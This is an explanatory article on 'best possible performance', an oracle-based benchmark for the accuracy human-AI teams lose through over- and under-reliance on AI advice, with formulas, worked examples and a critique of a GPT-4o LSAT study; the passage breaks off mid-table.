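# Best possible performance as a benchmark for human-AI teams: measuring the accuracy lost to inappropriate reliance

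## What best possible performance means

Best possible performance is a benchmark for a team of one person and one AI system that answer the same questions. It is the share of questions that at least one of them answered correctly. Researchers compare it with the team's actual accuracy and interpret the difference as accuracy lost by trusting the AI when it was wrong or ignoring it when it was right.

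The benchmark comes from research on how people use advice from AI, particularly from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so people have to decide whether to take its advice without knowing if it is correct. Best possible performance separates two kinds of failure that a plain accuracy score combines: questions that neither the person nor the AI could answer, and questions where one of them had the right answer but the team submitted the wrong one. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) named the human-LLM version in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, but the idea is much older.

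### Ten questions

Suppose a person takes a ten-question multiple-choice test. For each question, the person gives a *first answer* alone, then sees the AI's answer and either keeps the first answer or switches to the AI's. The answer the person then submits is the *final answer*, which counts as the team's.

| Question | First answer | AI's answer | The person's choice | Final answer | Oracle's answer |
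|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | none to make | right | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | keeps own answer | right | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | switches to the AI's | wrong | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | switches to the AI's | right | right |
| 8 | wrong | right | switches to the AI's | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | right | keeps own answer | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | keeps own answer | wrong | wrong |
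| **Number right** | **6** | **7** | | **7** | **9** |

The last column shows the results of an *oracle*, a hypothetical selector that knows the correct answers. For each question, the oracle submits either the person's first answer or the AI's answer, choosing a correct one whenever it can. Here it gets nine questions right, so the team's best possible performance is 90 percent. The team's actual accuracy is 70 percent. The *shortfall* is the difference between the two, 20 percentage points, and comes from questions 6 and 9.

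On question 6, the person switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one, which is *over-reliance*. On question 9, the person kept a wrong answer although the AI had the right one, which is *under-reliance*. On questions 5, 7 and 8, the person showed *appropriate reliance* by following the AI when it was right and keeping their first answer when it was wrong.

On questions 1 to 4 the person already agrees with the AI, so nobody can tell whether they are relying on it. Bo and colleagues therefore leave such questions out when they calculate rates of reliance. The questions still count towards the team's accuracy and the benchmark.

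In question 10, suppose the person chose option B, the AI chose option D, and the correct answer is A. The person gets the question wrong whether they keep B or switch to D. Bo and colleagues still count switching to D as over-reliance, reasoning that the advice could not have helped and that the person would at least have learned something by working through the question. A person can therefore over-rely on the AI without losing any accuracy, if they follow bad advice only on questions they would have missed anyway.

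The same idea works for numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right. Bo and colleagues let the oracle choose whichever estimate is closer to the true number, and they report the remaining error instead of the share of correct answers.

### Why the benchmark stays below 100 percent and above the better member

The oracle misses a perfect score because the person and the AI both answered question 10 incorrectly. It can only choose between their two answers, so it gets a question wrong whenever both of them do.

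Best possible performance can equal the accuracy of the team's *better member* but never fall below it. The better member is whichever of the two is more accurate overall when working alone, which in the example is the AI, at 70 percent. The oracle could match this score by submitting the AI's answer every time. It departs from the AI only on questions 5 and 6, where doing so gains a point.

How far the benchmark lies above the floor depends on which questions each member gets right. Suppose again that the person scores 60 percent and the AI 70 percent, on ten questions. If the AI is also right on all six questions the person gets right, the person adds nothing and the benchmark is 70 percent. If the person is right on all three questions the AI misses, the benchmark is 100 percent. The two overall accuracies can't determine where the benchmark falls in this range, so calculating it requires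 a record of each member's answers to each question.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) applies the oracle to pairs of language models and gives the limit in general form. The oracle's gain over the stronger model cannot exceed either the stronger model's error rate or the weaker model's accuracy. For the pair in the example, the smaller of these is 30 points. According to the paper, if the pair's average accuracy stays fixed, each extra point of difference between the models lowers the largest possible gain by half a point. A pair scoring 50 and 80 percent has the same average as a pair scoring 60 and 70, but its oracle can add at most 20 points to the stronger model instead of 30. The possible gain is smaller because the stronger model in the uneven pair makes fewer mistakes, and the highest possible accuracy is still 100 percent for both pairs.

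### Three questions about the same team

The ten-question test gives different answers to three questions that are easy to run together.

- *Does the AI help the person?* Yes. The person scores 60 percent alone and 70 percent with the AI.
- *Does the team beat its better member?* No. The team scores 70 percent, and so does the AI without the person. A team that did better than either member alone would show *complementarity*.
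- *Does the team use every correct answer it had?* No. It had a correct answer on nine questions and submitted seven.

Best possible performance answers only the last of these.

Confusing the first two has misled readers of published work. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier experiments in which an AI explained its recommendations to the people it advised. The experiments counted as successes because people became more accurate with the AI's help. In one of them, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI, a gain of 23.5 points. But the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time, so using its answers without the person would have added another 12.4 points.

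These averages give only a minimum for how far the hotel-review teams fell short of their best possible performance. An oracle would have scored at least 87.0 percent, because it never does worse than the better member, so the shortfall was at least 12.4 points. It was larger if people recognised some fakes that the AI missed, but the three averages are not enough to tell whether they did.

A team can outperform both of its members and still fall short of the benchmark. Had the person in the example switched to the AI's answer on question 9, the team would have scored 80 percent, which is 10 points above the AI and 10 below the benchmark. Conversely, when the weaker member is right only where the stronger one is also right, the benchmark equals the stronger member's accuracy. A team that reaches it has lost no accuracy to inappropriate reliance, but it shows no complementarity because none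 was possible. Bansal and colleagues suspect that something close to this happened in some of the experiments they reviewed, because the AI was so much more accurate than the people that its errors may mostly have been errors the people made too.

The team's *headroom* is the gap between the benchmark and the better member's accuracy. It is 20 points in the example and zero in the case just described.

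### Older versions of the idea

The calculation first appeared in psychology, in an attempt to explain why groups solve more puzzles than individuals. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) revisited a 1932 experiment by M. E. Shaw, in which 21 students working alone and five groups of four tried the same three puzzles. The groups did better, and Shaw attributed this to discussion among their members.

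Lorge and Solomon asked whether discussion was needed to explain the result. Suppose a group solves a puzzle whenever at least one member could have solved it alone. If a single person succeeds with probability *P*, a group of *k* people fails only when all *k* of them would fail, so the group succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-P)^k.$$

Three of the 21 individuals, or 14 percent, solved the puzzle of the husbands. From that rate, the formula predicts that 46 percent of groups of four will solve it. Three of the five groups did, but with so few groups the difference could easily be chance. The results were also consistent with the formula for a puzzle about moving discs between stations, where it predicted 33 percent and two of the five groups succeeded. The formula failed on a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. No individual solved that one, so it predicted that no group would, but three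 groups did.

This model uses the same rule as the oracle, but Lorge and Solomon treated it as a baseline, not a ceiling. A group that beat it would give evidence that talking adds something. Their second model lets members contribute different stages of a solution, so a group can succeed where every member alone would fail. Their formula also assumes that members succeed or fail independently. For the person and the AI in the example, this gives a 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 chance that both are wrong and a predicted benchmark of 88 percent, while counting the actual answers gives 90 percent.

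The social psychologist Ivan Steiner used the calculation to set an upper limit on group performance. Steiner (1966, 1972) wrote that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses, which is the productivity lost to poor coordination or weak motivation. In *Why Teams Don't Work*, Hackman (1998) recalls wondering as a doctoral student why the equation had no term for process gains. Hackman later concluded that the evidence did not justify one, because groups that meet usually do worse than the pooled work of people who never meet.

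The meaning of "potential" depends on the task. For a question that has one correct answer and that a group cannot usefully divide up, Steiner held that the best member's ability sets the potential. Jorgensen (1973) tested the equation on tasks of this kind in *Group size*, a dissertation with Steiner on its committee, and already used the phrase "best possible performance". Students answered eight multiple-choice questions alone and then again in groups of up to seven. A group had the potential to get a question right if at least one member had answered it correctly alone. The ten-question test is nearly the same, with a person and an AI in place of the students.

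Jorgensen expected larger groups to fall further below their potential. They did not, although their members reported more trouble coordinating. One explanation Jorgensen offers is that the less knowledgeable students in large groups tended to drop out of the discussion, which did not lower the group's score. Comparing a group's score with its potential shows how many answers it lost, but is a poor guide to how well its members worked together.

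Machine learning has its own version of this benchmark, called the oracle. Researchers often train several classifiers, which are programs that assign items to categories, and then look for a good way to combine their outputs. In *A theoretical study on six classifier fusion strategies*, Kuncheva (2002) derived error formulas for six ways of combining them, including averaging, majority vote and the oracle. Nobody could deploy the oracle, since it requires the right answer in advance, but *META-DES.Oracle* (2018) describes how researchers use it to judge how much a selection method could still improve.

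That room can look enormous. In an example from *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015), the best of five simple classifiers was right 53.5 percent of the time and the other four about half the time, while the oracle scored 99.5 percent. But chance alone can produce a high oracle score. On a question with two possible answers, five independent coin tosses include at least one correct answer about 97 percent of the time. Unlike a coin, each classifier in the example is reliably right in some regions of the data and wrong in others, and a selection method can try to learn which regions those are. The oracle's score alone cannot show whether the correct answers come from this kind of reliability or from chance. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) also raises the concern that correct answers reached by chance exaggerate the oracle's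 score, so it reports a second measure beside it.

Luck raises the oracle's score for human-AI teams in the same way. A person who guesses blindly among five options is right one time in five, and every lucky guess on a question the AI gets wrong adds to the oracle's score. Researchers who combine classifiers treat the gap between the actual score and the oracle's as room for improvement. Bo and colleagues, whose participants scored 46.1 percent on logic questions against a best possible 62.1 percent, describe the gap as performance lost to inappropriate reliance. That is a stronger interpretation, because it treats abandoning a lucky guess for plausible but wrong advice as a mistake.

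## Collecting the answers and calculating the shortfall

To calculate the shortfall, a researcher needs, for each question, the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, plus an answer key to mark them against. The arithmetic is short, but the result depends on how the researcher collected the answers.

### Why the person answers before seeing the AI

In most experiments, as in the ten-question test, participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from one another. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition of appropriate reliance on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which used a design of this kind.

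The first answer shows what the person would have done without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without it, researchers can't tell whether someone who submits the same right answer as the AI recognised good advice or knew the answer anyway. If both are wrong, the AI may have misled the person, or the person may have made the same mistake independently.

A face-matching experiment gives an idea of how often the second thing happens. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of pairs. For 40 pairs, the AI's answer appeared beside the photographs from the start. For another 40, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own.

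When people saw the AI's advice from the start, they submitted its wrong answer on 2.12 percent of pairs. When they answered first, they submitted it on 2.82 percent. This total includes 1.92 percent where they made the same mistake by themselves and never saw any advice, and only 0.90 percent where they gave up a right answer. People who saw the advice from the start gave no first answers, so there is no way to divide the 2.12 percent like this.

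If the AI's answer always appears with the question, the researcher observes only that answer and the final one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out what these two answers can still show when each question has two options. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains a right answer whenever people reject wrong advice and loses one whenever they reject right advice. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the team's therefore shows whether people improved on the AI, but not how well they would have done alone.

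With two options, a person who rejects every wrong answer from the AI always ends up with the right one, so Schoeffer and colleagues use 100 percent as the score for perfect reliance. Best possible performance is usually lower because the oracle misses any question that both the person and the AI would get wrong.

A second group who answer the same questions without the AI can supply some of the missing information. If the two groups are equally able, the second group's answers show how often people are right on the questions the AI gets wrong. That is enough to estimate best possible performance. Subtracting the advised group's accuracy from this estimate gives the average shortfall.

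In this design, the researcher never sees a person change their mind. Suppose that, on questions the AI gets wrong, 60 percent of people are right without it and 50 percent are right with it. The AI could have produced these averages by misleading 10 percent of people, or by misleading 20 percent while another 10 percent noticed a flaw in its explanation and so found the right answer.

### How answering first changes reliance

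Asking for a first answer can change how people treat the advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, so that their second stays closer to it than it otherwise would. A two-stage experiment may therefore show more under-reliance and less over-reliance than if the same people had seen the advice from the start.

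Kokje and colleagues also conclude that delaying the advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. People agreed with the advice less often when they had answered first, but this result is hard to interpret because in that condition they saw the advice only when it contradicted them. Advice shown from the start also appeared beside easy pairs, where nearly everyone would have agreed with it anyway. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which answering first did improve the team's performance, and concludes that the effect of the order is unclear.

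Showing the advice immediately can affect how much people rely on it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgments. People who judged a case before receiving wrong advice came closer to what the testimonies indicated than people who judged it afterwards. Bo and colleagues add that paid participants in an online experiment have little reason to think about a question when the answer is already on the screen, so their over-reliance may be artificially high. They wanted participants to work like a student who attempts a problem and then checks it with ChatGPT.

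That situation does occur, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that people often decide with an AI's recommendation already in front of them and never form an independent answer. A two-stage experiment measures the shortfall for people who have tried the question first. That shortfall may be a poor estimate for a loan officer who opens a file and sees the AI's recommendation at the top.

First answers also have to reflect real effort to show what people can do alone. Someone who knows that a second chance is coming may guess carelessly the first time, which would lower the benchmark. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for right answers at both stages, so participants had a reason to try each time.

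People also learn from the AI as they go. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with an AI's help, and noticed that repeated contact with it could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice on the next patient. So a late first answer may already reflect some of the AI's influence. Collecting every first answer before showing any advice would prevent this, but people would have to return to questions whose details they had forgotten.

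### Choosing the questions, the human and the answer key

An experiment on inappropriate reliance needs enough wrong advice, which a good AI rarely gives. Kokje and colleagues kept their AI at its natural accuracy, so each person saw only three wrong answers in a block of 40. They suspect that this left them too few cases to detect some differences. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting questions. Their AI told fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86 percent accuracy, but they chose 16 reviews, eight that it had classified correctly and eight that it had classified incorrectly. Bo and colleagues also gave right and wrong advice at equal rates, but caution that the human-AI team's accuracy in their experiment is not a realistic measure of how people would perform with the actual model.

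The benchmark needs the same caution, because it includes every question that the AI gets right. In the face-matching experiment, people's first answers were right on 74.4 percent of the pairs that the AI got wrong. With the AI at its natural accuracy, the benchmark was

$$92.5 + 7.5 \times 0.744 = 98.1 \text{ percent}.$$

If Kokje and colleagues had selected pairs so that the AI was right on only half of them, the benchmark for the same people would have been about 87 percent.

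A researcher who has set the AI's accuracy artificially can run this calculation in reverse to estimate the benchmark at the natural accuracy. The same correction is less reliable for the shortfall, which also depends on how people respond to the advice. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study in which people adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy even though nobody had told them what it was. People who are given wrong advice half the time probably become more suspicious than they would be of the real system.

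If many people answer each question, a researcher must also choose whether to treat each person as a separate partner for the AI or combine their first answers into a majority vote. On a question that the AI gets wrong and 60 percent of people get right, the oracle scores 60 percent with separate partners and 100 percent with the majority vote. If only 40 percent of people are right, the scores are 40 percent and zero.

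The benchmark can legitimately be based on a group's vote or on individuals' answers, but the two versions describe different teams. A benchmark based on the vote is the best possible accuracy for a group working with an AI, so the researcher needs a final answer from the group to compare with it. Comparing it with individuals' final answers would give a meaningless shortfall. For individuals, the researcher pairs each person's answers with the AI's, calculates the benchmark for each pair, and averages the benchmarks.

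The answer key can also be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues knew which hotel reviews were fake because crowd workers had written them for that purpose. In medicine, the truth often has to come from further validation or from a consensus of experts, which can be mistaken. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) name these two sources in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

Random errors in the answer key lower the benchmark more than they change the shortfall. Suppose that on a set of two-option questions, the person and the AI are both right on 80 percent, both wrong on 4 percent, and disagree on 16 percent. The true benchmark is then 96 percent. If the team settles three quarters of the disagreements correctly, its true accuracy is 92 percent and its shortfall is 4 points.

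If the answer key is wrong on a random 5 percent of questions, some answers that the person and the AI both got right will look like shared mistakes, and the measured benchmark falls to 92.2 percent. The team's measured accuracy drops slightly more, to 87.8 percent, so the shortfall grows from 4 to 4.4 points.

Errors in the answer key distort the results more when they favour one member of the team. If the experts who wrote the key tend to make the same mistakes as the participants, participants who reject correct advice from the AI will appear to have relied on it appropriately.

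### The formula for best possible performance

Let *h* be the share of questions on which the person's first answer is right, *a* the share on which the AI is right, and *b* the share on which both are right. Then

$$\text{best possible performance} = h + a - b.$$

Adding *h* and *a* double-counts the questions that both got right, so the formula subtracts them once. In the ten-question test, this gives 60 + 70 − 40 = 90 percent.

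The limits of the benchmark follow from the limits of *b*, which is at most the smaller of *h* and *a*. Substituting that value leaves the larger of the two, which is the better member's accuracy. At the other extreme, the person and the AI share as few right answers as possible. If *h* and *a* add up to less than 1, there may be no overlap at all, and the benchmark is then *h* + *a*. Otherwise the highest possible benchmark is 1. Altogether,

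$$\max(h,a) \;\le\; h+a-b \;\le\; \min(1,\,h+a).$$

A person who scores 30 percent and an AI that scores 40 percent can have a benchmark anywhere from 40 to 70 percent.

Where a team falls in this range depends on whether its members tend to fail on the same questions. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation φ (phi). To calculate it, a researcher records each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and correlates the person's column with the AI's:

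$$\varphi = \frac{b - ha}{\sqrt{h(1-h)\,a(1-a)}}.$$

If being right on a question has no connection with the other member being right, *b* equals *ha* and φ is zero. The share of questions that both get wrong is 1 − *h* − *a* + *b*, which is the same as (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) + (*b* − *ha*). Replacing the last bracket using the definition of φ gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-h)(1-a) + \varphi\sqrt{h(1-h)\,a(1-a)}.$$

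The first term is the share of shared failures to expect from unrelated errors. The second term adds to it when errors go together and subtracts from it when they tend to fall on different questions. Best possible performance is 1 minus the total. For a person at 60 percent and an AI at 70 percent, the results are:

| Correlation φ | Both wrong | Best possible performance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.53 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
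| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.30 | 18.7% | 81.3% |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 30% | 70% |

The correlation cannot reach 1 here because the two accuracies differ. Even if the AI is right on every question the person gets right, it is also right on some that the person misses.

Some positive correlation between human and AI errors is likely, because a blurred photograph or a badly worded question is hard for both. The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report imply that people's first answers were right on 88.3 percent of face pairs, and that the person and the AI were both right on 82.7 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 0.9 percent of pairs. They were both wrong on 1.9 percent, although φ was only about 0.12. A weak correlation can double the rate of shared errors when both are accurate, because shared errors would otherwise be very rare.

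### The eight patterns

Best possible performance depends only on the first answer and the AI's answer. Splitting the shortfall requires the final answer as well. Each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight patterns. The codes below give the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Pattern | What happened | Oracle's score | Team's score | Difference |
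|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | The person kept a right answer that the AI shared | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | The person abandoned a right answer that the AI shared | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 101 | The person kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 011 | The person corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | The person stayed wrong despite right advice | 1 | 0 | +1 |
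| 001 | The person found the right answer after both had been wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 000 | All three answers were wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Best possible performance is the total share of the six patterns in which the oracle scores 1. The team's accuracy is the total share of the four patterns that end in 1. Three patterns, 111, 101 and 011, belong to both totals and cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

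$$\text{shortfall} = P(100) + P(010) + P(110) - P(001).$$

*P*(100) is the accuracy lost to over-reliance, and *P*(010) is the accuracy lost to under-reliance. The other two terms cover cases that are neither. In pattern 110, the person had the right answer and the AI gave the same answer, but the person switched to a wrong one. In pattern 001, the person and the AI were both wrong, but the person then found the right answer, so the team gets a question right that the oracle could not.

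Campagner and colleagues use *agreement* to mean that whenever the person and the AI give the same answer, the final answer matches it. On the two-option questions they study, agreement makes *P*(110) and *P*(001) zero, so the shortfall is over-reliance plus under-reliance. Real teams do not always show agreement, and both 110 and 001 occur in the clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

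When a question has more than two options, codes that record only whether each answer was right don't show which wrong answer a person chose. Someone who starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and ends up wrong may have adopted the AI's answer or switched to a third option. Only adopting the AI's answer is over-reliance in the strict sense, so researchers should store the actual answers.

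They should also check how other papers define over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments took what they call the traditional view, in which accepting any wrong advice is over-reliance, whatever the person's initial answer. Under that view, both 000 and 100 are over-reliance. Another 10 experiments followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude 000. A figure based on the traditional view cannot be used as *P*(100), because it includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI.

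### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose 20 people each answer the same 200 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing advice from the same AI. This produces 4,000 sets of three answers: the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer. The counts below are invented.

| Pattern | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1,680 | 42% |
| 110 | 40 | 1% |
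| 101 | 440 | 11% |
| 100 | 240 | 6% |
| 011 | 600 | 15% |
| 010 | 360 | 9% |
| 001 | 80 | 2% |
| 000 | 560 | 14% |

The first answer is right in the four patterns that begin with 1, so *h* is 42 + 1 + 11 + 6 = 60 percent. The AI is right in the four patterns with 1 in the middle, so *a* is 42 + 1 + 15 + 9 = 67 percent. Both are right in patterns 111 and 110, so *b* is 42 + 1 = 43 percent. Best possible performance is therefore 60 + 67 − 43 = 84 percent.

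The final answer is right in the four patterns that end in 1, which gives the team an accuracy of 42 + 11 + 15 + 2 = 70 percent. The shortfall is 84 − 70 = 14 percentage points, and the formula splits it as follows:

$$14 = \underbrace{6}_{\text{over-reliance}} + \underbrace{9}_{\text{under-reliance}} + \underbrace{1}_{110} - \underbrace{2}_{001}.$$

This team is 3 points more accurate than the AI alone and 10 points more accurate than the people alone. It lost more accuracy by ignoring the AI when it was right than by following it when it was wrong. Together, these two kinds of inappropriate reliance lowered its accuracy by 15 points. The shortfall is smaller than that because the answers people corrected after both they and the AI had been wrong outnumbered the answers they abandoned after both had been right.

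Another 20 people, or another 200 questions, would give a somewhat different result. A bootstrap estimates how different. It treats the data as a stand-in for the wider population and draws new samples from them:

1. Draw 20 people at random from the original 20, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 200 questions from the original 200 in the same way.
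3. Take the answers of every drawn person to every drawn question, and calculate the shortfall and its parts from them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The researcher has to resample both people and questions because the 4,000 sets of answers are not independent. A stubborn person's stubbornness will affect all 200 of their sets, and a misleading question will mislead many of the 20 people who answer it. Kokje and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a regression by treating both participants and face pairs as random factors.

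The width of the interval depends on how much the shortfall varies among people and among questions. Suppose its standard deviation is 5 points among people and 20 points among questions. The variation among people adds 5²/20 = 1.25 to the squared standard error of the average, and the variation among questions adds 20²/200 = 2. The remaining variation adds about 0.3. The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 1.9 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 10 to 18 points.

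Resampling the 4,000 sets of answers one by one would instead give an interval of roughly 13 to 15 points, which is far too narrow. Recruiting 20 more people would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty would still come from the 200 questions.

### Rates of reliance

The shortfall is a share of all the questions. Many studies report rates instead, which show how often people made the right choice when they had a choice to make. Schemmer and colleagues defined the two usual ones. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of useful advice that people follow, where advice is useful if the first answer was wrong and the AI's answer is right:

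$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{P(011)}{P(011)+P(010)}.$$

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of harmful advice that people reject, where advice is harmful if the first answer was right and the AI's answer is wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{P(101)}{P(101)+P(100)}.$$

In the invented data, people followed useful advice in 600 of 960 cases (62.5 percent) and rejected harmful advice in 440 of 680 cases (64.7 percent). If both rates were 100 percent, neither over-reliance nor under-reliance would contribute to the team's shortfall. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect any real team to reach 100 percent on both, partly because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

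The two rates need to be considered together, because a person who ignored the AI completely would have a relative self-reliance of 100 percent. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation rejected 71.9 percent of harmful advice and 70.4 percent of useful advice, so they seem to have mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI's answer was. The researchers nevertheless took the 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

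Bo and colleagues use the same two rates, but they count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. Their second rate therefore covers every case in which the AI's answer is wrong and differs from the first answer. Switching between wrong answers lowers this rate, just as giving up a right answer does.

Suppose that in 360 of the invented cases the person and the AI gave different wrong answers, and that the person switched to the AI's answer in 240 and kept their own in 120. Schemmer and colleagues' definition excludes these cases, so relative self-reliance stays at 64.7 percent. Under Bo and colleagues' definition, the person rejected wrong advice in 440 + 120 = 560 of 680 + 360 = 1,040 cases, or 53.8 percent. Their definition also doubles the number of over-reliant choices from 240 to 480, but the accuracy lost to over-reliance is 6 points under both definitions.

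The choice of definition matters when researchers test ways to reduce over-reliance. A warning label that stopped all 240 switches between wrong answers, and changed nothing else, would raise the second version of the rate from 53.8 to 76.9 percent, even though the team would get no more questions right. The two definitions give the same rate on questions with two options, because a person and an AI who are both wrong must have given the same answer.

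*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a related measure, the accuracy of the final answers in cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The invented data contain 2,000 such cases, and people ended up right in 1,040 of them, or 52 percent. Both answers were wrong in 360 cases, so choosing between the two at random would have scored 41 percent on average, and an oracle would have scored 82 percent.

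Rates also leave out how often each kind of choice arises, so two teams with identical rates can have very different shortfalls. The accuracy lost to over-reliance is the rate at which people accept harmful advice, multiplied by the share of questions on which they receive harmful advice. The accuracy lost to under-reliance is the rate at which people reject useful advice, multiplied by the share of questions on which they receive useful advice.

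When people answered first in the face-matching experiment, they accepted 16.1 percent of harmful advice and rejected 40.8 percent of useful advice. Harmful advice arose on 5.6 percent of pairs and useful advice on 9.8 percent. Over-reliance therefore lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and under-reliance by 4.0. These losses account for the whole gap between the benchmark of 98.1 percent and the team's actual accuracy of 93.2 percent. Patterns 110 and 001 could not occur, because people saw advice and answered again only when the AI had contradicted them.

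Suppose Kokje and colleagues had instead selected pairs so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and that people had responded to harmful and useful advice at the same rates. People would have received harmful advice on 37 percent of pairs and useful advice on 5 percent. Over-reliance would have lowered accuracy by 6.0 points and under-reliance by 2.2. The researchers would have concluded that people's main mistake was trusting the AI too much, when at its natural accuracy their main mistake was trusting it too little.

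## A study of GPT-4o advice on logic questions and bean counts

Bo and colleagues calculated best possible performance for an experiment that tested whether a chatbot can present its advice in a way that helps people decide when to follow it. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI.

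The two logic questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Both were labelled "difficult" and had five options. In one, people had to choose the best explanation for why cyclists who always choose to wear a helmet have fewer collisions than those who wear one only on the road, although laws that make helmets compulsory do not reduce collisions. The best option was that only very careful riders wear helmets when no law requires it. The counting task used photographs of a jar of 403 chickpeas and a larger jar of 856 jellybeans. Both tasks need reasoning but no special knowledge, and people could not easily look up the answers.

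To control the quality of the advice, the researchers prepared right and wrong advice for each LSAT question and showed people one or the other at random, at equal rates. For each jar, they prepared five estimates, ranging from very low to very high. Bad advice could look careful, as with one estimate of 887 for the chickpea jar, more than twice the true number. It came from assuming that the jar was 12 centimetres tall and 7 wide, then dividing its volume by that of a chickpea.

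The results therefore describe how people respond to advice rather than what AI can do. GPT-4o is also an old model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that newer models that reason before answering have completed an LSAT without an error. People advised by one of those models would rarely see a wrong answer to such questions, so they would lose accuracy mainly by ignoring the advice.

### Four ways of presenting the advice

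The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four conditions, with about 100 people in each:

- *Plain advice* recommended an answer and explained it.
- *Disclaimer* added a reminder to verify the information, because the model might not know the full context.
- *Highlighting* marked words that GPT-4o had been unsure of when it generated the text. Words to which it had given a probability below about 37 percent appeared on red, and those below about 61 percent on pink.
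- *Implicit answer* left out the recommendation. On the LSAT, the advice argued for an option without naming it. For the jars, it stopped before the last calculation, so people had to do the division themselves.

All three changes are meant to make people think before they accept the advice. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had already tested the disclaimer in a classroom in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* and found that it reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance.

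Each participant received $1.28, plus a bonus of up to $0.26 for good answers before and after the advice. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that paying for both answers may have encouraged hedging. Someone unsure whether to choose B or D could submit B first and D second to improve the chance of earning at least one bonus. If the advice was D, that person would appear to have relied on it even if they did not find it convincing.

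### Accuracy on the LSAT questions

People working alone chose the right option 36.0 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. After seeing the advice, they were right 46.1 percent of the time. Bo and colleagues give the best possible performance as 62.1 percent, so people with advice fell 16.0 percentage points short.

The advice could have raised people's accuracy by 26.1 points, from 36.0 to 62.1 percent. The actual gain was 10.1 points, about 39 percent of what was possible. The researchers say the advice was right half the time, so anyone who copied every recommendation would have expected to score 50 percent, about 4 points more than people scored when they decided for themselves whether to follow it.

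These percentages come from only two questions. If the shortfall varies among questions as much as it does in the worked example with 200 questions, that variation alone gives the average a standard error of about 14 points. So the 16-point shortfall is a poor estimate of how much accuracy people would lose on LSAT questions in general.

### Do the LSAT figures fit together?

The published figures also conflict with one another. An LSAT question has one right option, so a person and an AI that are both right have chosen the same answer. The share of trials (each trial is one person's attempt at one question) in which both are right therefore cannot exceed the share in which they agree.

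Bo and colleagues excluded agreements when they calculated the reliance rates, and report that this left 87.1 percent of the LSAT trials. The person and the AI therefore agreed in 12.9 percent of trials and were both right in at most 12.9 percent. With first answers right 36.0 percent of the time and advice right 50 percent of the time, the formula for best possible performance gives

$$36.0 + 50 - 12.9 = 73.1 \text{ percent}$$

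as the lowest possible value. To get 62.1 percent instead, both would have to be right in 23.9 percent of trials, almost twice the share in which they agreed.

Any three of the four published figures can be true together, but they rule out the fourth:

| Figures assumed correct | What they imply | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
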